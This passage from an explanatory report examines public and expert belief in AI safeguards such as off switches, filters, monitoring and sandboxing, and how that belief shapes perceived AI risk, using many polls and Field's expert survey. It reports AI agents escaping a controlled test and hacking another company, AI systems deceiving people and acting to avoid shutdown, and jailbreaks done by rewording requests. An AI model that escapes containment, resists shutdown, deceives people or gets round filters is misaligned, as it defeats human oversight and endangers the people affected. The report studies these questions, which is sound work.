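# Belief in built-in AI safeguards and its effect on perceived AI risk

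## What a built-in safeguard is and how belief in one is measured

A built-in safeguard is any protection that the developer or operator puts into or around an AI system before harm occurs. The best-known example is the off switch, which here means any way for people to halt a running system, whether or not there is a physical switch. Many people who think about dangerous AI assume that whoever builds a powerful system will also build in a way to stop it, just as cars have brakes and factory machines have emergency stop buttons.

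Some people give this assumption as a reason when asked why they are not worried about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed people about a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 8.8% gave the reason that AI would be under our control. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), podcast host Luisa Rodriguez recalls hearing unworried people say "We will do AI safety properly". Experts make the same point. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the most common ones into statements for a survey of 111 experts.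 One of the statements was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

Whether AI systems will have built-in safeguards that work matters to anyone judging how dangerous AI is, and by September 2026 many people were doing so. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that a researcher's resignation post that month drew more than 110 million views, and that a mass audience discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. A reader who dismisses such a figure because developers will surely have built in a safeguard is predicting both that they will build one and that it will work. The reader's calm is reasonable if both predictions are right, but if either is wrong, the reader is underestimating the danger. People who assume that AI systems have no safeguards at all will tend to overestimate it.

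### The main kinds of safeguard

Safeguards act at different stages. Training a model to refuse comes first, before the public can use it. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb at home. Developers also invent attacks and train the model to withstand them. The resulting protection is built into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, people have got round this protection by writing requests in Morse code or Swahili, or by splitting them into harmless-looking steps, and although many of the best models now resist most such tricks, attackers keep finding new ones.

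Filters are separate software that runs while the model is in use, checking the user's text before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which collects passages from developers' published safety policies, includes the example of NeMo Guardrails, a software library from the chip company Nvidia. The library's input filters can reject a message or mask sensitive data in it before the model receives it, and its output filters can hold back the reply.

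Monitoring takes place while a model is in use and afterward. Staff or software look for signs of trouble in users' requests, the model's internal computations, or its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor might flag an account whose questions seem innocent individually but together amount to a plan for a cyberattack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that monitoring mainly detects and escalates problems, and that its value depends on whether an alert reliably leads to human review, restricted access, or a return to an earlier version of the model.

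Limits on access and tools are a different sort of protection because they work without anyone having to recognise a harmful act. The operator decides in advance what the system can reach. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) might be able to write code but not post to the internet or change files elsewhere on the computer. Engineers call this sandboxing. A sandboxed system cannot do jobs that require it to act in the world, which is often what customers want it for. Developers can also limit who uses a model, for example by releasing it to a small group first.

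Emergency measures come last, once something has gone wrong. They include using an off switch, withdrawing users' access and going back to an earlier model. A company that finds its new model helping fraudsters could take it offline and put the old one back the same day. That works only while the company still controls the model. Some developers publish a model's parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall them afterwards. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but the copies on private machines remain. The everyday assumption is mostly about emergency measures, though much of what developers install is meant to act long before they are needed.

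### Should, will, are, work

People discussing safeguards can easily confuse four claims: that developers should build them in, that they will, that they already have, and that the safeguards work. In an invented example, a pollster asks the same voter about each claim.

| Question | Her answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Should the law require an off switch in the most powerful AI systems? | Yes | The harm could be enormous |
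| Will the most powerful systems ten years from now have one? | Probably not | She expects their makers to let anyone download them |
| Can the company that runs today's leading chatbot shut it down? | Yes | The chatbot runs on the company's own computers |
| If that chatbot began to do serious harm, would the company stop it in time? | Doubtful | She thinks nobody would notice soon enough |

These answers don't conflict. Her neighbour might oppose the law because he is certain that companies will fit an off switch anyway. A poll with only the legal question would count her as a supporter of off switches and him as an opponent, although he has far more faith in them than she does.

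Survey questions about AI safeguards can measure demand, expectation or confidence, which are different attitudes. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 86% of American likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. This result measures demand, the wish that developers build safeguards in or that the law make them do it. It is weak evidence of expectation, the belief that developers will build them in, since a voter may want a guarantee because she doubts that one is coming. Confidence is the belief that the safeguards, or the people responsible for them, will do their job. The University of Queensland (2026) reports on confidence when it says that only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also reports on confidence when it cites a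 Pew Research Center finding from April 2025 that 59% of American adults have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Confidence differs from expectation because a person can distrust a company and still expect it to install an off switch, for example because its insurers require one.

The word "expect" is easy to misread. The University of Queensland article describes a gap between "what Australians expect and what experts assess". Here "expect" seems to describe a standard that people want AI to meet, as when passengers expect an airline to be safe, rather than a prediction that AI will meet it.

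Field's statement about turning AIs off combines several beliefs. To agree with it, an expert has to suppose both that a means of shutdown exists and that it would work on a misbehaving system, so doubting either is enough reason to disagree. One expert may disagree because copies of a model could be running on thousands of private machines, another because a capable system might resist being switched off, and a third because the company would lose too much money by shutting the system down. All three would choose the same point on the five-point scale.

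### Probability, worry and ratings

Perceived risk is how likely or how serious a person judges a harm to be. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to estimate a probability, say how worried they are, or answer a question like "How risky is this?" on a rating scale.

The probability a respondent gives depends heavily on the question, even though it looks like the most exact of these measures. Each respondent to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a 2023 survey of AI researchers, got one of three similar questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of them put the chance above 10%. Very small probabilities are even harder to measure. Karger, who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." His institute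 had asked college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When a follow-up asked the same pool of people to complete the phrase "1 in X", with the odds of death by lightning among the examples, the median was 1 in 30 million. The examples and the format changed together, so it is hard to know which caused the difference, but few of these respondents can have had a firm number in mind.

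A respondent's estimate may also depend on what they assume about safeguards. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. They reused one of the 2023 questions and added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The instruction excludes laws and outside pressure, but leaves each person to guess what protections the companies would add voluntarily. If two people both answer 50%, one may be estimating the risk from an AI system without safeguards, and the other the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

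Worry is only loosely related to perceived probability. People may worry a lot about an AI catastrophe they think very unlikely, because the outcome would be so terrible, or worry little about one they put at one in three, because it seems far away. The pilot study for *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* compared how likely people thought an illness was with how they felt about it. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the two answers correlated at 0.31 and 0.45 for cancer, in two rounds of measurement, and at 0.40 and 0.46 for gum disease. Correlations of this size mean that one answer accounts for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in the other. Most people know something about these illnesses, and there is no obvious reason to expect a stronger correlation for AI.

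Ratings also reflect other considerations, such as how bad the harm would be. In *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, Meier and Song (2025) had 1,352 American adults each judge one of four hazards (tornadoes, lead contamination, heatwaves or bad air) on five-point scales. People who were asked the general question "How risky is…?" first gave an average rating of 4.08. Answers to the questions about concern, worry and fear averaged about 2.8. One could accurately report from this survey either that Americans find these hazards very risky or that they are only moderately worried about them.

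Meier and Song mainly studied the effect of question order, which they randomized. The average answer to the general question fell from 4.08 to 3.74 when it came after the specific ones. The average for questions about consequences, which included the worry items, fell from 3.29 to 2.98 when they followed questions about probability. Order did not affect the probability answers. None of the hazards was AI, but the result is a reason for caution about any survey that asks people about off switches shortly before asking how dangerous they find AI.

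The choice of measure could hide an effect of belief in safeguards. Someone who comes to believe in the off switch might think a disaster less likely, but just as severe if it happened. A study that measured only perceived severity would find no effect.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Polls can show how many people hold a view if the question separates demand, expectation and confidence, but they are much weaker at showing why people hold it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists other obstacles: attitudes to AI have many sides, what "AI" refers to keeps changing, and the research is scattered.

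Correlations can show that belief in safeguards and low perceived risk occur together, but not why. In Field's survey, experts who agreed that we can always turn AIs off also tended to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The belief might reassure them, or they might already think the risks are overstated and cite the off switch to justify that view. Field also found that experts with this outlook knew less about the concepts of AI safety research, so limited familiarity with that research could explain both answers.

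Separating these possibilities requires an experiment. Researchers would describe an AI system to two randomly assigned groups, mention an off switch to only one of them, and compare how dangerous each group finds the system. Measuring people before and after an event is a weaker design, as Kestin and Soares's study illustrates. Their audience's median estimate of the risk from AI rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band over about an hour of talk, discussion and questions. But there was no comparison group, the 89 people in the analysis had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker was Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the audience may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers the second time. Even a well-run experiment has limits, since a belief someone has just formed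 from reading a paragraph may not have the same effect as one they have held for years.

Checking whether people's beliefs about safeguards are correct requires evidence from the developers and their systems. Company documents are the natural place to look for which safeguards exist. The most useful are safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer says which protections it will apply for which dangerous capabilities. A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence of what it has installed unless an outsider has checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

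Tests and incidents provide evidence about whether the safeguards work. An incident can prove that a particular safeguard failed under real conditions, which no document can do. Incidents cannot provide a failure rate, however, because a filter's success in blocking a dangerous request is seldom reported. Testers can count both successes and failures, but only for the attacks they thought to try.

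## Opinion polls on what the public expects

A survey of 2,000 US adults, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, seems to come closer than any other poll to asking people what protections they expect AI to have. The consultancy Bryson Gillette ran the poll between September 29 and October 5, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the fullest results. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of future system and said how they thought each would be developed. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" meant systems that far outdo the best humans at almost every kind of thinking.

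Half of respondents expected Expert-level AI to be developed "quickly with minimal safeguards", as the Future of Life Institute quotes the answer option. In all, 75% thought that someone would develop it, 15% thought that technical limits or the government would prevent it, and 10% were not sure. So at most about a quarter expected it to come with more than minimal safeguards. For Superhuman AI, 67% thought that someone would develop it, 23% thought that it would be prevented, and 11% were not sure. "Minimal safeguards" was again the most common answer, though fewer than half chose it.

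The result is weaker evidence about beliefs in off switches than it seems. The answer option combines speed with safeguards, so someone who expected a slow but careless build-up had no obvious answer to choose. The word "minimal" is also vague. A respondent who assumes that every company can switch off its own computers, but will do little else for safety, could still choose "minimal safeguards".

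Question order may also have affected the answers. In the published results, the ratings of benefits and risks come before the question about how AI will be developed. If the questionnaire used the same order, respondents had just considered loss of control and human extinction as reasons not to build Superhuman AI when they reached that question.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents' knowledge by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. Among those who got at least 12 right, 86% expected Expert-level AI to be developed and 8% expected something to prevent it. Among those who got 7 or fewer right, the figures were 59% and 26%. Just under half of all respondents knew that AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew that AI systems can act to avoid being shut down. People who have never heard of a system resisting shutdown have little reason to doubt that an off switch would work.

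### The question that pollsters have not asked

Pollsters do not appear to have published any poll on whether the public expects the creators of AI to add emergency measures. They have asked whether there should be an off switch, whether the government will act and whether people trust AI companies, but people who give the same answer to any of these questions could hold very different beliefs about the switch itself.

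In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 US adults whether they expected government policy to make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways". Only 6% said it certainly would and 26% said it probably would, while 47% said probably not and 20% said certainly not. Among Republicans, 52% expected government policy to achieve this, compared with 20% of Democrats. Some of that gap probably reflects feelings about the Republican president rather than about AI. "Appropriate" use could also mean anything from stopping students cheating to stopping someone building a weapon. Because the question was about government policy, people with no faith in Congress might still assume that engineers at an AI company will fit an off switch without being told to.

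Australians seem similarly doubtful about their government. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians. When made to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Most (83%) also believed that regulation was already behind the technology. This is the only poll discussed here from outside the United States, and two countries provide limited evidence about "the public" in general.

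Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) used open questions, which avoid suggesting answers to respondents. In March and early April, 1,087 US adults recorded their spoken views on AI. Lack of regulation was among the most common worries, and a few people said, unprompted, that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control. These remarks are too few to establish a trend, but they show that people can doubt the makers' control without a pollster suggesting it.

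California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that about 11% of the outlet's responding readers thought humans can maintain control over increasingly advanced AI, while 69% disagreed. These readers chose to take a survey on the subject, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for Californians or Americans as a whole. The question also doesn't measure belief in safeguards, since someone may expect companies to install every safeguard they can think of and still doubt that humans will stay in control.

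The share of the public that believes powerful AI will have a working off switch is therefore unknown. It could be small, given how little people expect of governments and companies, or large, because almost everyone has turned off a machine and few people have seen one fail to turn off. Pollsters could do much to find out by asking people whether the companies building the most powerful AI will include a way to shut it down, and whether it would work if the system were doing serious harm.

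### Trust in the companies

There is better evidence on confidence than on expectation. Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults over four days ending on September 20, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had "not gone far enough" to keep the technology from doing society serious harm. (By coincidence, 73% also said it mattered more to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries. That answer is about priorities and says nothing about the companies.)

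Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published ten days later, found that only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. The last two groups total 74%, 15 points more than the 59% with little or no confidence in Pew's poll of April 2025. But Pew asked about companies rather than their leaders, and people often judge bosses more harshly than firms, so the difference can't be read as a fall in trust.

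Low trust also does not have to mean low confidence in safeguards. In the May CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. Someone who distrusts an AI executive for either reason may still think the company is able to shut down its own product and would want to if the product threatened its profits. The Reuters/Ipsos question is better on this point because it is about preventing harm, although "not gone far enough" could mean that protections are missing, that they are weak, or that companies should try harder in general.

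Trust also varies with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. People who did well on the test of AI's abilities most often chose international scientific organisations, while those who did badly most often chose the technology companies building it.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Polls that repeat the same questions over time have so far found very little sign that incidents like this weaken people's faith in safeguards.

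Quinnipiac, which has the longest series, asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that it had reached 55% by March 2026. In September, after the incidents, it was 53%, so all of the measured rise came before the summer. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that Americans cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it, with the sharpest change among young adults.

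In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly 4 points, so chance alone could account for the rise.

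Panel surveys re-interview the same people, so they detect changes of mind better than separate polls do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 Americans who answered in both February–March and June–July, in samples of about 1,300 each time. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which was not statistically significant. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose significantly, from 49% to 61%, which suggests that people's views on AI-related issues can change within a few months. However, the second round ended on July 19, before OpenAI had revealed its agents' part in the attack, so it serves mainly as a baseline. A third round would be more informative on this point than any poll now available.

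Comparing results from different pollsters can't fill the gap. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* cites 71% from an earlier Economist/YouGov poll. In October, the AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found 64%, as reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The lower figure is weak evidence that the incidents calmed people down, because the two organisations recruit respondents differently and may have offered different answer options.

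The flat trend doesn't prove that the incidents had no effect either. The repeated questions are all about harm or regulation in general, so a person could lose faith in AI safeguards without changing their answers. Someone who already thought AI would do more harm than good, for example, would still give that answer. Even a clear jump in September would have been hard to interpret, because the same weeks brought a researcher's public resignation and calls from AI companies themselves for a slowdown, which 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed.

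### What people want

Demand for safeguards is high in every poll. The best-known figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters (*AI Toplines*, 2026). In that survey, 86% agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%), but lower among voters under 35 (74%).

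The question didn't define the switch or specify who would hold it and what it would cost. The AI Policy Institute points out that researchers apply the idea to several measures, including controlling the specialised chips that AI needs, withdrawing access to a model already in use, and cutting a data centre's power or network connection. A voter who agreed might have pictured a red button in a server room, and it is hard to think of a reason to oppose that.

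Most people still favour AI safety measures when poll questions mention that development could be slower. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Gallup found that 80% favoured keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if progress was slower, while 9% favoured the opposite. In a 2025 Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

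In the October AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some respondents surely had an off switch in mind, and one truck driver mentioned the film *Terminator* to reporters. But "human control" can also mean human oversight of everyday decisions, which would not stop a runaway system. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes people who are fairly comfortable with AI assisting in decisions such as hiring, as long as a person makes the final call.

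Australians have an even higher standard. According to Noetel, an associate professor of psychology, 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Here too, "expect" means demand rather than predict. Noetel compares this standard with experts' forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

His article gives the main inputs but not every step. On his figures, commercial flights kill about 150 people a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day with about 330 people on each. His AI estimate uses expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The 600,000 is an expected value, not a count of current deaths. It is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill, spread over the years until 2100.

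The comparison with flying depends heavily on the assumed death toll. Over about 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year come to 45 million. For a 2% chance of catastrophe to produce 45 million expected deaths, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average, more than a quarter of humanity. At the same 2% chance, AI would be about 1,400 times as deadly as flying if the catastrophe killed 800 million people, and about 14,000 times as deadly if it killed 8 billion. Noetel may have combined his inputs differently, but any version of the calculation needs a death toll, which nobody can observe in advance.

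The figure of 4,000 deserves little trust because it divides a forecast about something that has never happened by a count from accident records. On the 2% estimate, there is a 98% chance that the deaths never occur. The finding that AI is riskier than aviation is much more reliable. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, its chance of happening by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 70,000 for AI to match aviation's 150 deaths a year. Anyone who puts the chance higher, as the forecasters Noetel cites do by a wide margin, should agree that AI falls short of the standard that 94% of Australians say they want.

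### Why wanting an off switch is no sign of expecting one

The table groups the main results by what they measure.

| Measures | Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | How will Expert-level AI be developed? | About half: "quickly with minimal safeguards" |
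| Expectation (government) | CBS News | May 13–15, 2026; 2,064 US adults | Will US government policy make sure that AI "is used in appropriate ways"? | 32% will, 67% will not |
| Expectation (government) | Noetel | Published January 2026; 933 Australians | Is the bigger worry too little regulation or too much? | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| Confidence | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to September 20, 2026; 1,277 US adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worry that they have not |
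| Confidence | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; US adults | How much trust do you have in the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or none |
| Confidence | Noetel | As above | Do you trust technology companies to ensure AI safety? | 23% do |
| Demand | AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 US likely voters | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree |
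| Demand | Quinnipiac University Poll | As above | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support |
| Demand | AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published October 2026; US adults | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very |
| Demand | Noetel | As above | How safe should AI be, compared with commercial aviation? | 94% at least as safe |

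*Questions are paraphrased except where quoted.*

Many people who want strong AI safeguards do not expect them. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about 50% expected Expert-level AI to arrive quickly with minimal safeguards. Those shares add up to about 123%, so at least about 23% of the sample must have held both views. The true overlap is probably larger, since this is the minimum.

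In Quinnipiac's results, 86% favour independent standards and 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders, so at least 60% of Americans both want the standards and distrust the people who would have to meet them. Distrust may well be one reason they want the standards.

Party differences also suggest that wanting safeguards and expecting them are separate attitudes. Republicans and Democrats were 5 points apart on whether there should be an off switch, but 32 points apart on whether the government would make sure that AI is used appropriately. If the two attitudes were the same, the gaps would probably be closer in size, though the comparison is rough because the questions are about different things.

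Among Bryson Gillette's respondents, those who knew most about AI were the most likely to oppose developing Expert-level AI under current conditions (71%, compared with 45% of those who knew least). They were also the most likely to think that someone would develop it anyway.

### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

A small change in the alternatives a poll offers can greatly change the result. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% of the same voters chose the ban. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

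The off switch question asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, not to choose between alternatives. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, especially when they haven't thought much about the subject. In YouGov (2026), majorities of Americans agreed with most of five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV and by prominent AI leaders and critics. The AI Policy Institute used the agree/disagree format for three statements about controlling AI, and 82% to 86% of respondents agreed, higher than support for anything in its forced choices. Some of the difference must come from the subject, but the format probably added a few points. It can't have created the majority, because only 6% disagreed.

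The order of the questions is another problem. Just before the off switch question, the same voters considered a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. That statement combines two claims, so someone who accepts only one has no good answer. It also introduces the danger that an off switch is supposed to deal with. Four questions after the off switch, 56% of voters said they were more concerned than excited about AI. That figure may partly reflect the earlier questions, but measuring their effect would require asking half the sample in a different order.

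Some poll questions are more openly leading. Demand Progress, a campaign group, asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Respondents only had to think this was possible to say yes, and the examples made it vivid. Even so, only 63% said yes.

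The sponsors of several of these polls have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build smarter-than-human AI, and its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has used its polling to argue that AI companies are "wildly out of step with what the public wants". Its results on public demand nevertheless agree with those of polls from other sources. Gallup obtained its 80% figure in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned mainly with American technological competitiveness, and Quinnipiac and AP-NORC got similar figures without a campaign group's backing. Sponsorship seems to affect the tone of the reporting more than the size of the majority. Campaign press releases seldom describe public opinion as "mixed", but *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, funded by the university and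 several foundations, describes American opinion that way.

The finding that half of Americans expect minimal safeguards comes from a single survey, whose sponsor wrote that AI companies "actively hamper efforts to create any meaningful guardrails". The sponsor matters most for findings about expectations, because no other pollster has repeated the question. The survey also dates from October 2025, before the incidents and public warnings of the following summer.

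## Surveys and interviews on what AI experts expect

People who build and study AI systems are better placed than the public to judge whether an off switch would work. The most direct evidence of their views is Field's survey of 111 AI experts, in which 35% agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

Field invited people who had at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning job or had published at least one peer-reviewed paper. Most of the 1,090 invitations went to people with papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also supported the survey. About 10% of those invited replied.

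Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each then read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. One passage was a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another was a Wired news story that didn't mention human extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. The table gives answers from before the reading.

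| Statement | Agree (all experts) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
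| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

*Statements are paraphrased. The last three columns are average scores on the five-point scale.*

These experts' answers varied slightly more on the off-switch statement than on any of the other eight. Their average score was 2.76, just below the midpoint of 3. The 65% who didn't agree include people who chose the midpoint, so the share who doubt the off switch is smaller than that.

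### How far to trust the 35%

If the 111 experts were a random sample, the 35% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 26% and 44%. The margin may be slightly wider, because some of the 111 may not have rated the statement. Field's breakdown of careers only works out to whole numbers of people if 86 respondents gave their profession, and if only those 86 rated the statement, the margin would be about 10 points.

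The margin of error covers only random sampling error, and a larger problem is that nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. If half of the 979 people who didn't respond believe in the off switch, the true figure for everyone Field invited is about 48%, which is outside the margin. Field notes that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely. Both effects would make the 35% figure too low.

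The figures for safety researchers come from very few people. They made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be about ten people out of 111 or eight out of 86, and their average scores fit a group of seven. Seven scores averaging 1.29 add up to 9, and the lowest possible total is 7, so none of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. Most of the safety researchers came through the same fellowship, so their unanimity may reflect what its members read and discuss as much as what safety researchers in general believe.

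Only about 14 of the people surveyed worked in industry, so the difference between academics and industry staff is too small to show that people at AI companies trust the off switch less than university researchers do.

In the survey, nearly 40 people with machine learning credentials believed in the off switch, so the belief is not confined to laypeople. The survey does not support the claim that experts in general consider the problem solved. It is much weaker evidence about whether developers will build in a means of shutdown, since an expert may reject Field's statement only because they doubt the switch would always work.

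### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field found that certain answers tended to go together and described two outlooks. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" outlook think of AI as software. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. They would treat a misbehaving AI like a frozen program, closing it and fixing the bug.

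The other outlook is "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who hold it compare future AI systems to a species rather than a tool. They expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, which would give those systems a reason to avoid being switched off.

The two outlooks also go with different views on when we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field's survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off switch statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

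The two outlooks are groups of beliefs, and many experts hold some from each. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the survey, 43% said that people overstate the catastrophic risks and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have said both, assuming the same people rated both statements. By the same reasoning, at least 12% believed in the off switch and also thought researchers should be concerned.

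Field also asked experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One cited the belief that "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", and another cited the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans.

### What researchers said in interviews

Field's statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in conversation. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers about the future of AI. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, both machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked what the researchers thought of them.

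Field based the survey on the top nine objections from 42 of these interviews. The off switch statement is therefore a tidied-up version of something researchers said in their own defence when an interviewer pressed them on the dangers. This makes it a realistic test of a common view, but some experts who think an off switch would usually work may have disagreed because the statement says "always".

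The interviews are more informative than the survey about what researchers expect developers to do. One of Gates's arguments was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether this argument was valid. Some who rejected it predicted that developers would test their systems, catch the problems and add safeguards before release. Others thought the problem would be solved in the normal course of AI development, or that nobody would give an AI a goal that led to dangerous behaviour.

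Gates also argued that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it off. Opinion was again split. The most common objections were that developers wouldn't train a system in a way that created this incentive, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching it.

These are predictions about safeguards, so they are better evidence of what experts expect than any of the agreement figures in Field's survey. They are mostly about protections that act early, such as testing, careful design and supervision. The website's summary doesn't include an off switch among the common objections, though it was among the nine most common in the interviews that Field analysed. Gates's team also had the impression that many researchers thought other people were handling the problem, whether at AI companies, in government or in society at large, which could leave nobody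 working on it if everyone in the field assumed the same.

The interviews are less useful for counting how many experts hold each view. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, without a full second check. The team described the category for problems that would be solved along the way as very mixed.

The interviews are also old, dating from before the release of ChatGPT, when most discussion of powerful AI agents was hypothetical. Someone who said in 2022 that testing would catch problems before release might answer differently now that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company during a test.

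### Will AI escape human control within ten years?

A study based mainly in Germany gives a rough idea of how experts and the public differ on loss of control. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might be or do in ten years, one of which was that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans".

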